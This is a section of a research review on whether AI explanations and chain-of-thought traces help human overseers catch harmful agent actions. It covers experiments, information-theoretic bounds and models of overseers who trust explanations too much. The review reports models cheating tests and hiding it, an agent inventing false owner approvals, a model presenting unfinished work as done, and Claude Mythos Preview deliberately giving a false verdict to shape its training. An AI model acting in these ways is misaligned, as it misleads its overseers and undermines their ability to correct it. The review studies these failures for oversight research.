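| | Similar examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
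| | Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Words for the predicted label | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| | Words for both labels | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| | Adaptive | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| | Expert | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Words for the predicted label | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| | Words for both labels | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| | Adaptive | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
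| | Expert | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The hotel review data come from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Online workers, 80 per condition, each judged whether 20 reviews were genuine or deceptive. A simple classifier that was right 87% of the time supplied the predicted label. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the most weight in the classifier, and the random heatmap shaded words picked at random. The examples were the genuine review and the deceptive review most similar to the one being judged.

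The gains depend on the comparison group. Lai and Tan's control group saw only the review and, at 51.1%, did no better than chance. People who also saw the classifier's label scored 61.9%. Adding a heatmap to the label raised accuracy to 72.5%, and adding examples raised it to 69.7%. These gains of 10.6 and 7.8 points match the reanalysis, so its comparison group evidently saw the label. Nobody had told that group how accurate the classifier was. Adding a sentence that said the classifier was 87% accurate, with no explanation, raised people's accuracy to 74.6%, higher than either the heatmap or the examples did.

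The random heatmap produced most of the gain that the real heatmap did, even though randomly chosen words can point a reader to the evidence only by luck. It seems to have worked by increasing reliance, which is how often a person follows the AI's recommendation, right or wrong. Lai and Tan report that people followed the recommendation 78.7% of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4% of the time with the random one.

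Discrimination, which is how well a person tells right recommendations from wrong ones, seems to have contributed little. Someone who followed 78.7% of the labels, with no idea which were right, would score

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2%.

People with the real heatmap scored 72.5%, only about one point more. Someone who followed every label would have scored 87%.

More reliance improved accuracy in this task because the classifier was far better than the people, but approving more actions doesn't always help an overseer. If an explanation leads someone to approve an extra 10% of all actions, regardless of which are safe, the payoff per action rises by 0.05 in the routine queue and falls by 0.10 in the risky one.

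The sentiment data leave much less room for this effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, about as often as unaided people. Around 100 people per condition judged 50 reviews each. They earned five cents per correct answer, plus a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they couldn't reach by always following the AI. Some explanations highlighted only words supporting the predicted label, while others also highlighted words supporting the other label. The adaptive version highlighted words for both labels only when the AI's confidence was low. In the expert version, one of the researchers picked the phrases.

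Here the comparison group saw the AI's confidence as well as its recommendation. This group scored 89% on beer reviews, ahead of both the AI and unaided people (82%). The confidence figure already indicated when the AI might be wrong, so the highlights had to improve on that. On the same reviews, highlighting words for the predicted label made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the average effect was nearly zero.

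Guo, Ustun and Hullman attribute the difference between the two experiments to human-complementary value. Unaided people had captured only about a fifth of the available information in the hotel reviews, so explanations could add a lot. In the sentiment tasks, the explanations contained almost nothing that people's decisions didn't already reflect. That account fits the sentiment results well but doesn't explain why random highlights gained 0.07. The comparison is also harder to interpret because only one of the control groups saw the AI's confidence.

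### An audit in which a language model played the judge

The third demonstration uses explanations drawn from a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks that activity into many separate features, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable pattern. Guo, Ustun and Hullman trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test text, they picked one of the two models at random. The judge saw the text and what the model had generated from it, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments.

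Because the choice was random, the test text alone could not reveal the answer, but the output and the features could. An explanation may therefore tell even an ideal reader something new in this case.

| Number of features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

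A language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the feature descriptions and stood in for the human judges. The gains therefore measure how much the features helped that model, and a human auditor might do better or worse.

An ideal reader gained nothing more from the features after the third. The simulated judge kept improving up to the fifth but remained well short of the ideal reader. The judge failed to use much of the available information, which suggests training the judge before adding more features. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, uses this audit to argue for setting a benchmark like the ideal reader in advance. Without one, researchers who get a disappointing result can't tell whether the technique failed or the task was too easy or too hard.

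### Highlighting what people miss

An explanation could direct people to any part of the case they overlook. Guo, Wu and colleagues designed one for this purpose. They started from SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among its inputs according to how much each one moved it, averaged over different combinations of inputs. Their version, ILIV-SHAP, instead divides up how much the AI's prediction could improve on the decisions people make by themselves. Calculating this requires a sample of those decisions, which the researchers collected beforehand.

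In a preregistered experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house. The researchers disguised two of these, the year of remodeling and a rating of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered scales, so that people would struggle to use them. One AI used all six facts, with some noise added, and the other used only the four understandable ones. The two were about equally accurate.

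Some participants saw no explanation, some saw SHAP values, and others saw SHAP values with highlights on the facts that ILIV-SHAP scored highly. The table shows how much the AI's help reduced participants' average error, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI using all six facts | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) |
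| AI using four facts | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

When the AI used all six facts, the highlights improved on both ordinary SHAP values and no explanation by about one percentage point, while ordinary SHAP values did no better than no explanation. People shown the highlights did not seem to achieve this by following the AI more closely, since on average their final estimates were further from its predictions than those of the other two groups.

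The other AI's highlights made people do worse, by about the same amount. That AI had no information about the two disguised facts, so its highlights could only draw attention to facts that people already understood. Likewise, an overseer who sees highlights on everything might give too much weight to details they had already considered.

Guo, Wu and colleagues also expected the AI with more complementary information to help people more overall. Averaged over the three kinds of explanation, it took off 6.24 points and the other AI 5.96, a difference that was not statistically significant. They acknowledge building the complementarity into the task as a proof of concept. For real approval prompts, someone would have to find out what information the overseer was missing, which this study did not require.

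### Must an explanation let the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help with a decision only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's recommendation. In the paper's example, an AI reports whether there is a way through a maze, and a person can confirm a "yes" by following a highlighted path, which is much quicker than solving the maze. This resembles NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is fast.

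Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of the path through a maze would still help a person verify the answer. Some explanations can confirm only one of the possible answers, since a path that runs through a wall doesn't show that the maze has no solution. If the question is which of three exits is closest, the person needs the paths to all three.

They argue that most explanations in published experiments describe how the AI reached its answer but don't make the answer easy to check. The words highlighted in a film review may look convincing even when the AI has labeled the review incorrectly. An explanation may also have an obvious flaw when the label is correct, and a person who notices the flaw still has to solve the problem from scratch.

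Fok and Weld classify 29 results from past studies. In 21, the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In three more they did, but they also did so without the explanation. The remaining five are clear successes, and they are the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation enabled verification. However, they made that judgment when the studies' results were already public.

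Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that verifiability matters only to the extent that an explanation directly reveals the true state, and that an explanation can help without doing so. For example, learning that an agent is often wrong doesn't let an overseer verify any particular command, but it may lead them to check the log more carefully. The house-price experiment supports this argument. The highlights didn't let anyone verify a price, but they still reduced people's errors with one of the AIs.

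Part of the dispute comes from using different tests. Fok and Weld ask whether the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Behavioral value compares people with the explanation to people without it. The heatmaps for hotel reviews pass the second test, with a gain of 0.10, but fail the first, because people scored 72.5% and the classifier 87%. The second test is the relevant one for deciding whether to show an explanation in a permission prompt. Fok and Weld's test is better suited to deciding whether to have a person in the loop at all.

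The maze also shows that Fok and Weld's claim hardly conflicts with the redundancy proof. A solution path can be computed entirely from the maze, so it adds nothing for an ideal reader, but it saves a person a long search. A redundant explanation probably helps most dependably by letting a person verify the AI's answer, even if that isn't the only way it can help.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld rank verifiability above faithfulness. Suppose the agent proposes to delete branches and lists the date of the last change to each. The overseer can look up those dates, and they are relevant to the decision even if the agent chose the branches by name alone.

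## Why faithfulness and information come apart

The list of dates was useful without being faithful. An explanation can also report the agent's real reasons and still give no hint of the harm. The overseer's decision depends on whether explanations of harmful actions differ from explanations of safe ones.

Suppose an agent always picks branches to delete by name and never checks who uses them. It explains every deletion with "the name matches `old-*`; no check on who uses it", which is completely faithful. That admission was a warning when only some requests included it, but now every request does, so it can't help the overseer tell a harmful deletion from a safe one. The explanation is worth nothing in the risky queue because the overseer still blocks everything there.

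Now suppose a second agent does look for each branch's owner, and writes "the owner approved this" when it can't find one. The sentence is always false, but if it appears with 90% of harmful deletions and no safe ones, an overseer who has learned the pattern can use it to spot harmful requests. In the risky queue, this makes the sentence worth 0.8 − 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.62 per action. An overseer who believes the sentence will approve the harmful deletions it accompanies.

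### A trace that is always reversed

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) contains a toy model that is an extreme version of the second case. In it, a language model gets a programming task and some tests its code must pass. Its reasoning trace describes either ordinary problem-solving or a plan to cheat, and its code either solves the task or cheats the tests. The table shows how often each combination occurs in three versions of the language model.

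| | Unrelated | Matching | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace, honest code | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Ordinary trace, cheating code | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Cheating trace, honest code | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Cheating trace, cheating code | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Information in the trace | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last row is the mutual information between trace and code, which is how much seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. The code cheats half the time in all three versions, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss. An unrelated trace doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Matching and reversed traces both eliminate it, because a reader who knows whether the trace is reversed can use it to predict perfectly whether the code cheats.

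Swapping the labels "flag" and "clean" is a garbling that adds no noise, and swapping them back undoes it, so Blackwell's order also ranks the two signals equally. In the risky queue, a fully reversed explanation is worth 0.80 per action to an overseer who knows the labels are swapped, the same as full disclosure. An overseer who takes it at face value approves every harmful action and blocks every safe one, for an average payoff of −1.80.

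The code also has to stay the same. If the agent's developer releases a new version that reverses only a random half of its traces, the traces carry no information, and the overseer may not notice for some time.

Anwar and colleagues faced a practical form of this problem when they trained models to write traces that carry more information about the output. That goal alone would reward a private code as much as plain English, so they added a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given trace. They tested training with and without the penalty on a small model previously trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it. An AI monitor reading the original model's traces caught 1.4% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the honest solutions. Training for information alone raised the share of cheating caught to 54.5% and the false alarm rate to 20.1%. With the penalty, the rates were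 37.4% and 3.9%.

At those rates, explanations in the routine queue would be worth about 0.05 per action after the first kind of training and about 0.13 after the second. In the risky queue, they would still be worth nothing after either kind.

### How much accuracy a trace can add

In an earlier paper, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a general limit on what a trace can contribute. Call the prompt X, the trace Z, the output O, and the property that somebody wants to detect Y, for example whether the output is harmful. A monitor guesses Y from the prompt and the trace. The gain δ is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that has both, minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that has only the prompt. They prove that

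0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(Y; Z | X)).

The conditional mutual information *I*(Y; Z | X) measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If a user asks an agent to wipe a live database, a trace that only repeats the request may contain many alarming words, but it adds no information beyond the prompt.

The limit is loose for the half-disclosing explanations of the risky queue. Someone who always guesses "safe" is right 80% of the time, and someone who also uses the flags is right 90% of the time, so δ is 0.10. The mutual information is about 0.27 bits (0.19 nats), which puts the upper limit at about 0.61. For a full bit, as in the toy model, the limit exceeds 1 and so doesn't restrict δ at all. The limit is most useful when a trace carries no information about the harm, because it then implies that no reader, however skilled, can gain anything from the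 trace.

The limit also applies to accuracy, not payoff. Those ten extra points of accuracy add no payoff in the risky queue. The earlier method B adds no accuracy in the routine queue, because a flagged action there has a 19% chance of being harmful and "safe" is still the best guess. But its explanations are worth about 0.22 per action, because 19% is above the 10% threshold.

A second result explains how a trace can be closely tied to what the model does and still be useless to a monitor:

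*I*(O; Z | X) = *I*(Y; Z | X) + *I*(O; Z | Y, X).

The left side is all the information the trace gives about the output. The right side splits it into information about the property of interest and information about everything else. A trace might let a reader predict exactly which branch names the command will contain, without helping them at all to judge whether anybody needs those branches. In that case, all the information is in the last term.

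Both results assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. If so, the trace is redundant, in the sense of the previous section, for an ideal reader who can see the finished command.

### The dispute over traces as explanations

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that real traces often leave out what mattered. In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the correct option in a set of multiple-choice examples was always in the same position. Models learned the pattern and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their traces never mentioned the position and gave other reasons for whatever answer the model had picked. In later tests that put the answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

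One model wrote that the long side of a triangle was 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of table lookup. But when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits.

Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a trace as a sufficient explanation without further checks. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using such traces present them as a way to interpret the model. They also discuss the view that an unfaithful trace can be useful. Their example is a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it from textbook medicine. The justification is made up after the fact, but a doctor can check it. They object that such a justification may lead to too much trust and hide biases that only the real computation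 would reveal.

In a December 2025 reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that tests with planted hints confuse unfaithful traces with incomplete ones. A trace is unfaithful if it misrepresents the computation, and incomplete if it leaves something out, as any short account of a vast parallel computation must. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. At least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with a trace that didn't mention the hint.

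They then looked for signs that these traces still influenced the answer. In one test, they gave a model the question without the hint, along with the trace it had written when the hint was included. The hinted answer became more likely, even though the trace never mentioned the hint. So the trace had carried part of the hint's influence and wasn't just a justification added afterwards.

They also sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% for the Gemma model and below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples hardly raised the chance.

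Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace can leave out a hint and still be relevant to the answer. But the difference between an unfaithful explanation and an incomplete one matters less to an overseer than to a researcher. If the explanation for a harmful action doesn't reveal the problem, it counts as a miss in the disclosure rate either way. An approval prompt also normally comes with only one trace, so the overseer gains little from the chance that one of 16 traces would have mentioned the problem.

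### When the model has to write its reasoning down

One response to the hint experiments is that the hints were too easy to use. A model can use "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so there is no particular reason to expect the hint in the trace. But if a model can't do a harmful task without working it out in writing, some of that working should be visible.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this in August 2025 by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered. According to its *June–August 2025 Progress Report*, when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the trace that the model was using one. More complex reasoning was easier to detect.

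The monitor had to judge whether the model had used a clue, which is easier than judging whether the trace described the model's reasoning accurately. A model that secretly uses a clue may have to produce calculations unrelated to the question. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026) reports such an effect in mathematics, where relying on a clue can leave a mismatch in the trace that a monitor can detect. Such a trace is misleading about how the model reached its answer but, like the second agent's invented approvals, it is a good sign that something is wrong.

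A mismatch is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026) finds that correct answers to school mathematics problems often come with invalid traces, and more often on harder problems. An overseer who blocked every action with a faulty step in its trace could raise many false alarms.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues identified a gap in the argument from necessity. A model may need its trace to reach the answer without needing it for the part of the reasoning that the monitor is meant to check. In their example, a model diagnosing a patient has to write out the steps that convert laboratory values into familiar units. It can then take the patient's age into account in a single step that it doesn't write down.

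To test this, they compared how often a model gave a certain answer with and without some attribute in the prompt. If it gives the answer 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without, then at least 10 of every 50 answers given with the attribute, or a fifth, depended on it. A trace that reports the key influences on the answer should mention the attribute in at least a fifth of those cases. To make sure the trace was necessary, they kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without a trace.

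On a hard thyroid-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. These influences were almost never disclosed in the traces. Bürger and colleagues tested models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, which are smaller than the leading commercial models, on harmless tasks rather than real misbehavior.

Their results are consistent with METR's if a trace's reliability depends on whether the harmful part itself requires reasoning. The models in METR's study had to reason about the clue, while the diagnosis task required reasoning only about other things. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when a model must spend many consecutive steps on the property in question, but they have not yet tested this.

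This suggests that a trace is more likely to show an overseer an elaborate plan than a careless assumption. An agent plotting to get around a permission system would probably have to write some of its plan down, but an agent can assume in one step that nobody needs a branch with "old" in its name. That assumption might not appear in the trace, even if the agent then writes a page of reasoning about the syntax of the deletion command.

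### Traces from frontier models in 2026

Evidence about the most capable models is patchier. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarizes evaluations by Guan and colleagues as showing that most frontier models are "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". An appendix to *Monitorability Is Trainable* collects published cases in which a model's output did not match what its trace suggested.

OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety tests, describes coding tasks that were impossible because the necessary tools were missing. The model wrote in its trace that the tools were missing, and often wrote about whether to tell the user, but its final response could still present unverified work as finished. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, more often wrote in its trace that it would proceed as though the changes had gone through. Although this plan was worse, it gave a monitor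 reading the trace a better warning of what the model would do.

The same card covers false promises to keep working after the conversation ends. GPT-5.6 made far fewer of these, but when it made one, its trace often contained a plan to avoid doing so. Each figure for how well a monitor could predict such promises is based on only two to five responses, too few to estimate the rate with much confidence.

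In another case, from summer 2026, the trace showed that a model had knowingly given a false verdict. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to judge whether another model had followed an instruction. In its reasoning, Mythos Preview identified the correct label, "non-compliant", but it returned "compliant" because it expected developers to use the true label to train against behavior it valued. Someone who saw only the verdict would have had no reason to doubt it.

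These cases were published because they are striking, so they can't show how often traces and outputs don't match. They do show that the direction of the mismatch varies, so an overseer can't apply a fixed correction, as they could if the trace were always the reverse of the output.

### From AI monitors to human readers

Nearly all of these measurements use AI systems as the readers. The upper limit on accuracy also applies to people, since no reader can extract information that the explanation doesn't contain, but measurements with AI readers don't show how close people get to that limit.

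Anwar and colleagues split a real reader's shortfall into two parts. If ε measures how far the reader's probabilities for Y are from the ideal reader's, the gap in accuracy is at most √(2ε), and

ε ≤ information gap + elicitation error.

The *information gap* arises when the reader misjudges what the agent will do after writing a given trace. Suppose when an agent writes "tidy up the stale set", it then deletes branches from the shared server 90% of the time, but the reader thinks it does so only 70% of the time. The *elicitation error* arises when the reader misjudges the output itself. Suppose half of the agent's deletions are harmful, but the reader thinks 30% are.

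The theory measures both errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard penalty for using the wrong probabilities, which is zero when they are right. Here the errors are about 0.12 and 0.09, so the reader's accuracy could fall short of the ideal by up to 64 percentage points, though the real shortfall may be far smaller. Separating the errors is more useful than this upper limit because they have different remedies. The reader can reduce the first with more experience of this agent's traces and the second by learning more about what its commands do.

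A model that monitors its own traces can predict its own behavior exactly, so it has no information gap. A human overseer can't predict the model's behavior exactly, but doesn't need to at an approval prompt, where the proposed command is already visible. The remaining problem is mostly elicitation error.

Elicitation error can be large even for capable AI monitors. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues had models analyze computer code for security flaws, then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and even a reference answer. It got 42% of the grades right on one model's analyses, while grading everything "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models' analyses, it recognized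 only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

Two people did better than the jury with the same material. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.56 with each other, while the jury scored about 0.15 with either of them. In one case, a model claimed that hidden characters in a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this, but both people rejected it because the functions involved all stop reading at the same character.

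That is encouraging for human oversight, but the comparison was with two careful readers, at least one of them an expert, on a few dozen cases. A programmer approving the fortieth command of the afternoon probably won't read as carefully. Li and colleagues could also tune their jury on 30 graded examples, whereas an overseer often never learns which approvals were mistakes. Without that feedback, it is hard to discover that "the owner approved this" is a bad sign, and an overseer who hasn't discovered it may well find the sentence reassuring.

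An AI monitor's success can also be weak evidence that the trace was informative. In a second study by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified which of a model's answers had changed because of a cited authority. A simple rule that used only the final answers did just as well, so the trace may have contributed nothing.

Finally, people often see something other than the trace that researchers study. Li and colleagues distinguish between the raw trace, the summary that a provider may release in its place, and the explanation on the user's screen. A summary written from the trace alone is a garbling of it, so an ideal reader can't learn more from the summary than from the trace. The summary may also omit the hesitation or change of mind that would have made an overseer check more closely. A detection rate measured on raw traces therefore doesn't estimate the disclosure rate of the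 one-line description in a permission prompt.

---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I left out METR's August 2025 post (S5). According to the researcher's note, the tool blocked the text as "not to be used", with an instruction not to seek it elsewhere. The researcher asked you to confirm its use, and I saw no confirmation. The section lacks the detailed clue design, strict and relaxed faithfulness, the 3-in-21,272 result and the detector's 99.3% and 96.2% figures. I took METR's finding from its progress report (S11) instead. If you clear the post, this material belongs under "When the model has to write its reasoning down".

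## What happens when the overseer trusts the explanation too much

An overseer who applies a detection rate for raw traces to the one-line descriptions on their screen may badly overestimate how often those descriptions disclose harm. The explanation can then make their decisions worse, which couldn't happen if they knew the disclosure rate.

### Taking explanations at face value

A face-value reader is an overseer who treats a partially faithful explanation as if it were fully faithful. In the running example, this reader believes that every harmful action comes with a flag, and so approves every action with a clean explanation. In the risky queue, that earns 0.8 − 1.8(1 − φ) per action, where φ is the true disclosure rate.

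| True disclosure rate | Payoff if the overseer knows the rate | Payoff for a face-value reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1.00 |
| 30% | 0 | −0.46 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.10 |
| 55.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When explanations flag 80% of harmful actions, a reader who takes them at face value does as well as one who knows the rate, because both approve an action when its explanation is clean. Of 100 actions, 20 are harmful, and at a rate of 30% the explanations flag only 6 of them. The face-value reader approves the other 14 along with the 80 safe actions, gaining 80 and losing 126, for a net loss of 46. Without explanations, the same reader would have blocked everything and lost nothing.

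The face-value reader expects to earn 0.80 at every disclosure rate, so their own assessment gives them no warning. Whitmeyer (2026) points out in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* that information always looks better than none when judged by the beliefs of the person using it. In *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, Braghieri (2023) gives the example of a driver looking for the way into a German parking garage. A driver who knows they can't read German will look up the signs, but one who wrongly thinks they can may drive in through the exit and hit an oncoming car. Braghieri therefore values information by letting people choose according to their own beliefs but calculating the results with the true probabilities, which is also the method used in the table.

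### The condition for harm

Over-trust doesn't have to be total to do damage. Write φ̂ for the disclosure rate that the overseer believes in. An overseer who blocks by default will approve on a clean explanation if φ̂ is at least the break-even rate φ*, which is 56% in the risky queue. The payoff from doing so depends on the true rate, and the earlier formula for it can be rearranged as

*pL*(φ − φ*),

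where *p* is the prior and *L* the loss from approving a harmful action. This is negative if φ is below φ*. As long as there are no false alarms, the explanation therefore leaves the overseer worse off than no explanation exactly when

φ < φ* ≤ φ̂.

The size of the overseer's error matters less than whether the break-even rate lies between the true rate and the rate the overseer believes. An overseer who believes the rate is 60% when it is 50% loses 0.10 per action. One who believes it is 100% when it is 60% loses nothing, because approving on clean explanations is still the right policy at 60%.

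Over-trust that is harmless at low stakes can become harmful when the stakes rise. At a disclosure rate of 80%, the face-value reader of the risky queue earns 0.44 per action when the loss is 9. If the loss is 99, the break-even disclosure rate rises to 96% and the same reader loses 3.16 per action. An overseer who has learned to trust an agent's explanations of file edits could make this mistake when the agent starts proposing irreversible deletions.

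Better explanations can also do harm if trust grows faster than disclosure. Suppose a developer raises the disclosure rate from 20% to 40%, and the overseer's estimate of it rises from 30% to 70%. Before, the overseer blocked everything and earned 0. Now they approve actions with clean explanations and lose 0.28 per action, entirely because of the added trust. Braghieri proves that with two states and two readings, a more informative signal never hurts a person whose interpretation stays fixed, provided they know which reading points to which state.

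In the routine queue, with a loss of 9, the overseer approves by default, and a clean explanation doesn't change that choice. The payoff is 0.50 + 0.45φ whatever the overseer believes about φ, so even an explanation that never discloses anything does no harm. If the loss in that queue is 99, over-trust becomes dangerous because the overseer would otherwise block.

False alarms can also mislead an overseer who approves by default. Suppose explanations in the routine queue flag 20% of harmful actions and 20% of safe ones, so a flag doesn't indicate whether an action is harmful. An overseer who blocks every flagged action earns 0.40 instead of 0.50. In either queue, the overseer does worse when a flag, or the absence of one, moves them away from a default that was right.

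### Too little trust, and mistakes that cancel

An overseer who trusts the explanation too little blocks every action and earns 0 if φ̂ is below φ* and the true rate is above it. At a true rate of 80%, they give up 0.44 per action in unfinished work, but they are no worse off than if they had seen no explanation.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, formally model such a reader. Their reader gives weight τ to the signal being what it is supposed to be and the remaining weight to some other source, then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. Suppose a company says its agent's explanations disclose 80% of harmful actions, and the overseer thinks they disclose none if that claim is false. With τ at 0.6, the overseer acts as though the rate were 48% and keeps blocking in the risky queue. This distrust wastes 0.44 per action if the company is right, but blocking is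 correct if the company has exaggerated and the true rate is 48%.

Such a reader may also become suspicious because a message is improbable. Noor and Yang give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so unusual that the recipient may suspect a scam. They also cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of the subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust the source of their information. This is some evidence that not everybody takes what they read at face value.

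Errors about the explanation can interact with errors about the queue. *The benefits of being misinformed* (Roel and Staab, 2021) studies people who misperceive information and may also start with wrong beliefs. Those who don't realize they misperceive tend to do worse than those who do, because they don't allow for it. But the paper shows that a wrong initial belief can sometimes help them.

For example, suppose an overseer of the risky queue believes that explanations disclose 80% of harmful actions, when they actually disclose 50%. The overseer approves actions with clean explanations and loses 0.10 per action. If they also believe that 40% of the queue is harmful, when only 20% is, they estimate a chance of harm of about 12% after a clean explanation and correctly keep blocking. Correcting only the second error would make their decisions worse, because they would go back to approving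 actions with clean explanations.

Braghieri notes that an explanation can also be worth more to a mistaken overseer than to a well-informed one. An overseer who mistakes the risky queue for the routine one approves everything and loses 1.00 per action. Half-disclosing explanations would reduce that loss to 0.10, a gain of 0.90, although they are worth nothing to an overseer who knows the queue is risky.

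### Why overreaction is worse than underreaction

An overseer overreacts to an explanation when they move their belief further from the prior than Bayes' rule warrants, and underreacts when they move it less far. If the overseer can only approve or block an action, underreacting can't make an explanation worse than none. Suppose an underreactor reads an explanation and wrongly approves the action. The correct chance of harm must then be above 10%, and their estimate must be at or below 10%. Their estimate lies between the prior and the correct figure, so the prior must also have been below 10%, and they would have approved the action without the explanation. The same reasoning applies when they wrongly block an action.

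An overreactor has no such protection, because their belief moves past the correct one. In the risky queue at a disclosure rate of 30%, a clean explanation should lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of harm from 20% to 15%. A reader who takes the explanation at face value lowers it to 0%, which is below the 10% line.

Morris and Shin (1997) worked out when information can't hurt a person who applies Bayes' rule with the correct prior but misunderstands how signals arise. Braghieri extended the analysis to people who have the wrong prior or don't follow Bayes' rule. For two states and two signals, Braghieri proved that information is never harmful in any decision if and only if the person's belief after each signal lies between the true prior and the correct updated belief.

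von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, consider an adversary who knows how a person misreads signals and designs the decision they will face. The adversary doesn't see which signal the person received. Against an overreactor, one option is enough. It looks attractive only at the exaggerated belief, and a person with correct beliefs would always refuse it. By multiplying the payoffs, the adversary can then make the expected loss as large as they like.

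The adversary can't cause any expected loss to an overseer who underreacts. If such an overseer wrongly accepts an option after one signal, the option must already have looked acceptable at the prior. It must therefore produce a gain after some other signal that is large enough to outweigh the mistake.

The face-value reader of the risky queue can lose at most 1.00 per action in the running example because the payoffs are fixed. Higher stakes raise that limit, and if they are high enough, even a very good explanation becomes dangerous for this reader. At a disclosure rate of 95%, if a harmful action loses 999, the reader loses about 9.2 per action on average. An overseer who knew the disclosure rate would calculate a 1.2% chance of harm after a clean explanation and block the action, since the threshold for blocking at those stakes is 0.1%.

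Whitmeyer's example of overreaction fits the approve-or-block decision well. Half of all actions are harmful. Approving a safe action earns 20, approving a harmful one loses 30, and blocking earns 0, so the overseer should approve only if the action is at least 60% likely to be safe. One of the two possible readings proves that the action is harmful. After the other, which we can call a clean explanation, the correct chance that the action is safe is 9/16, or about 56%, so the overseer should still block it. An overreacting overseer puts the chance at 5/8, or 62.5%, and approves.

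They expect to earn

20 × 5/8 − 30 × 3/8 = 1.25,

but the true expected payoff is

20 × 9/16 − 30 × 7/16 = −1.875.

Eight in nine actions come with a clean explanation, so the overseer loses about 1.67 per action on average. The explanations disclose 22% of harmful actions, but the overseer believes they disclose 40%, and the break-even rate is 33%.

### When a better explanation leads to worse decisions

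Underreactors never do worse with an explanation than without one, but they can do worse with a better explanation than with a poorer one. Whitmeyer shows this with the same payoffs and prior. Suppose a third of actions raise a flag, which proves harm, and the rest have clean explanations and a 75% chance of being safe. A more detailed version splits the clean explanations into two equally common kinds. Actions with a mildly reassuring explanation have a 62.5% chance of being safe, and those with a strongly reassuring one have an 87.5% chance.

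An overseer who follows Bayes' rule approves after any clean explanation and earns 5.00 per action with either version. A second overseer underreacts, moving only halfway from the prior to the correct belief.

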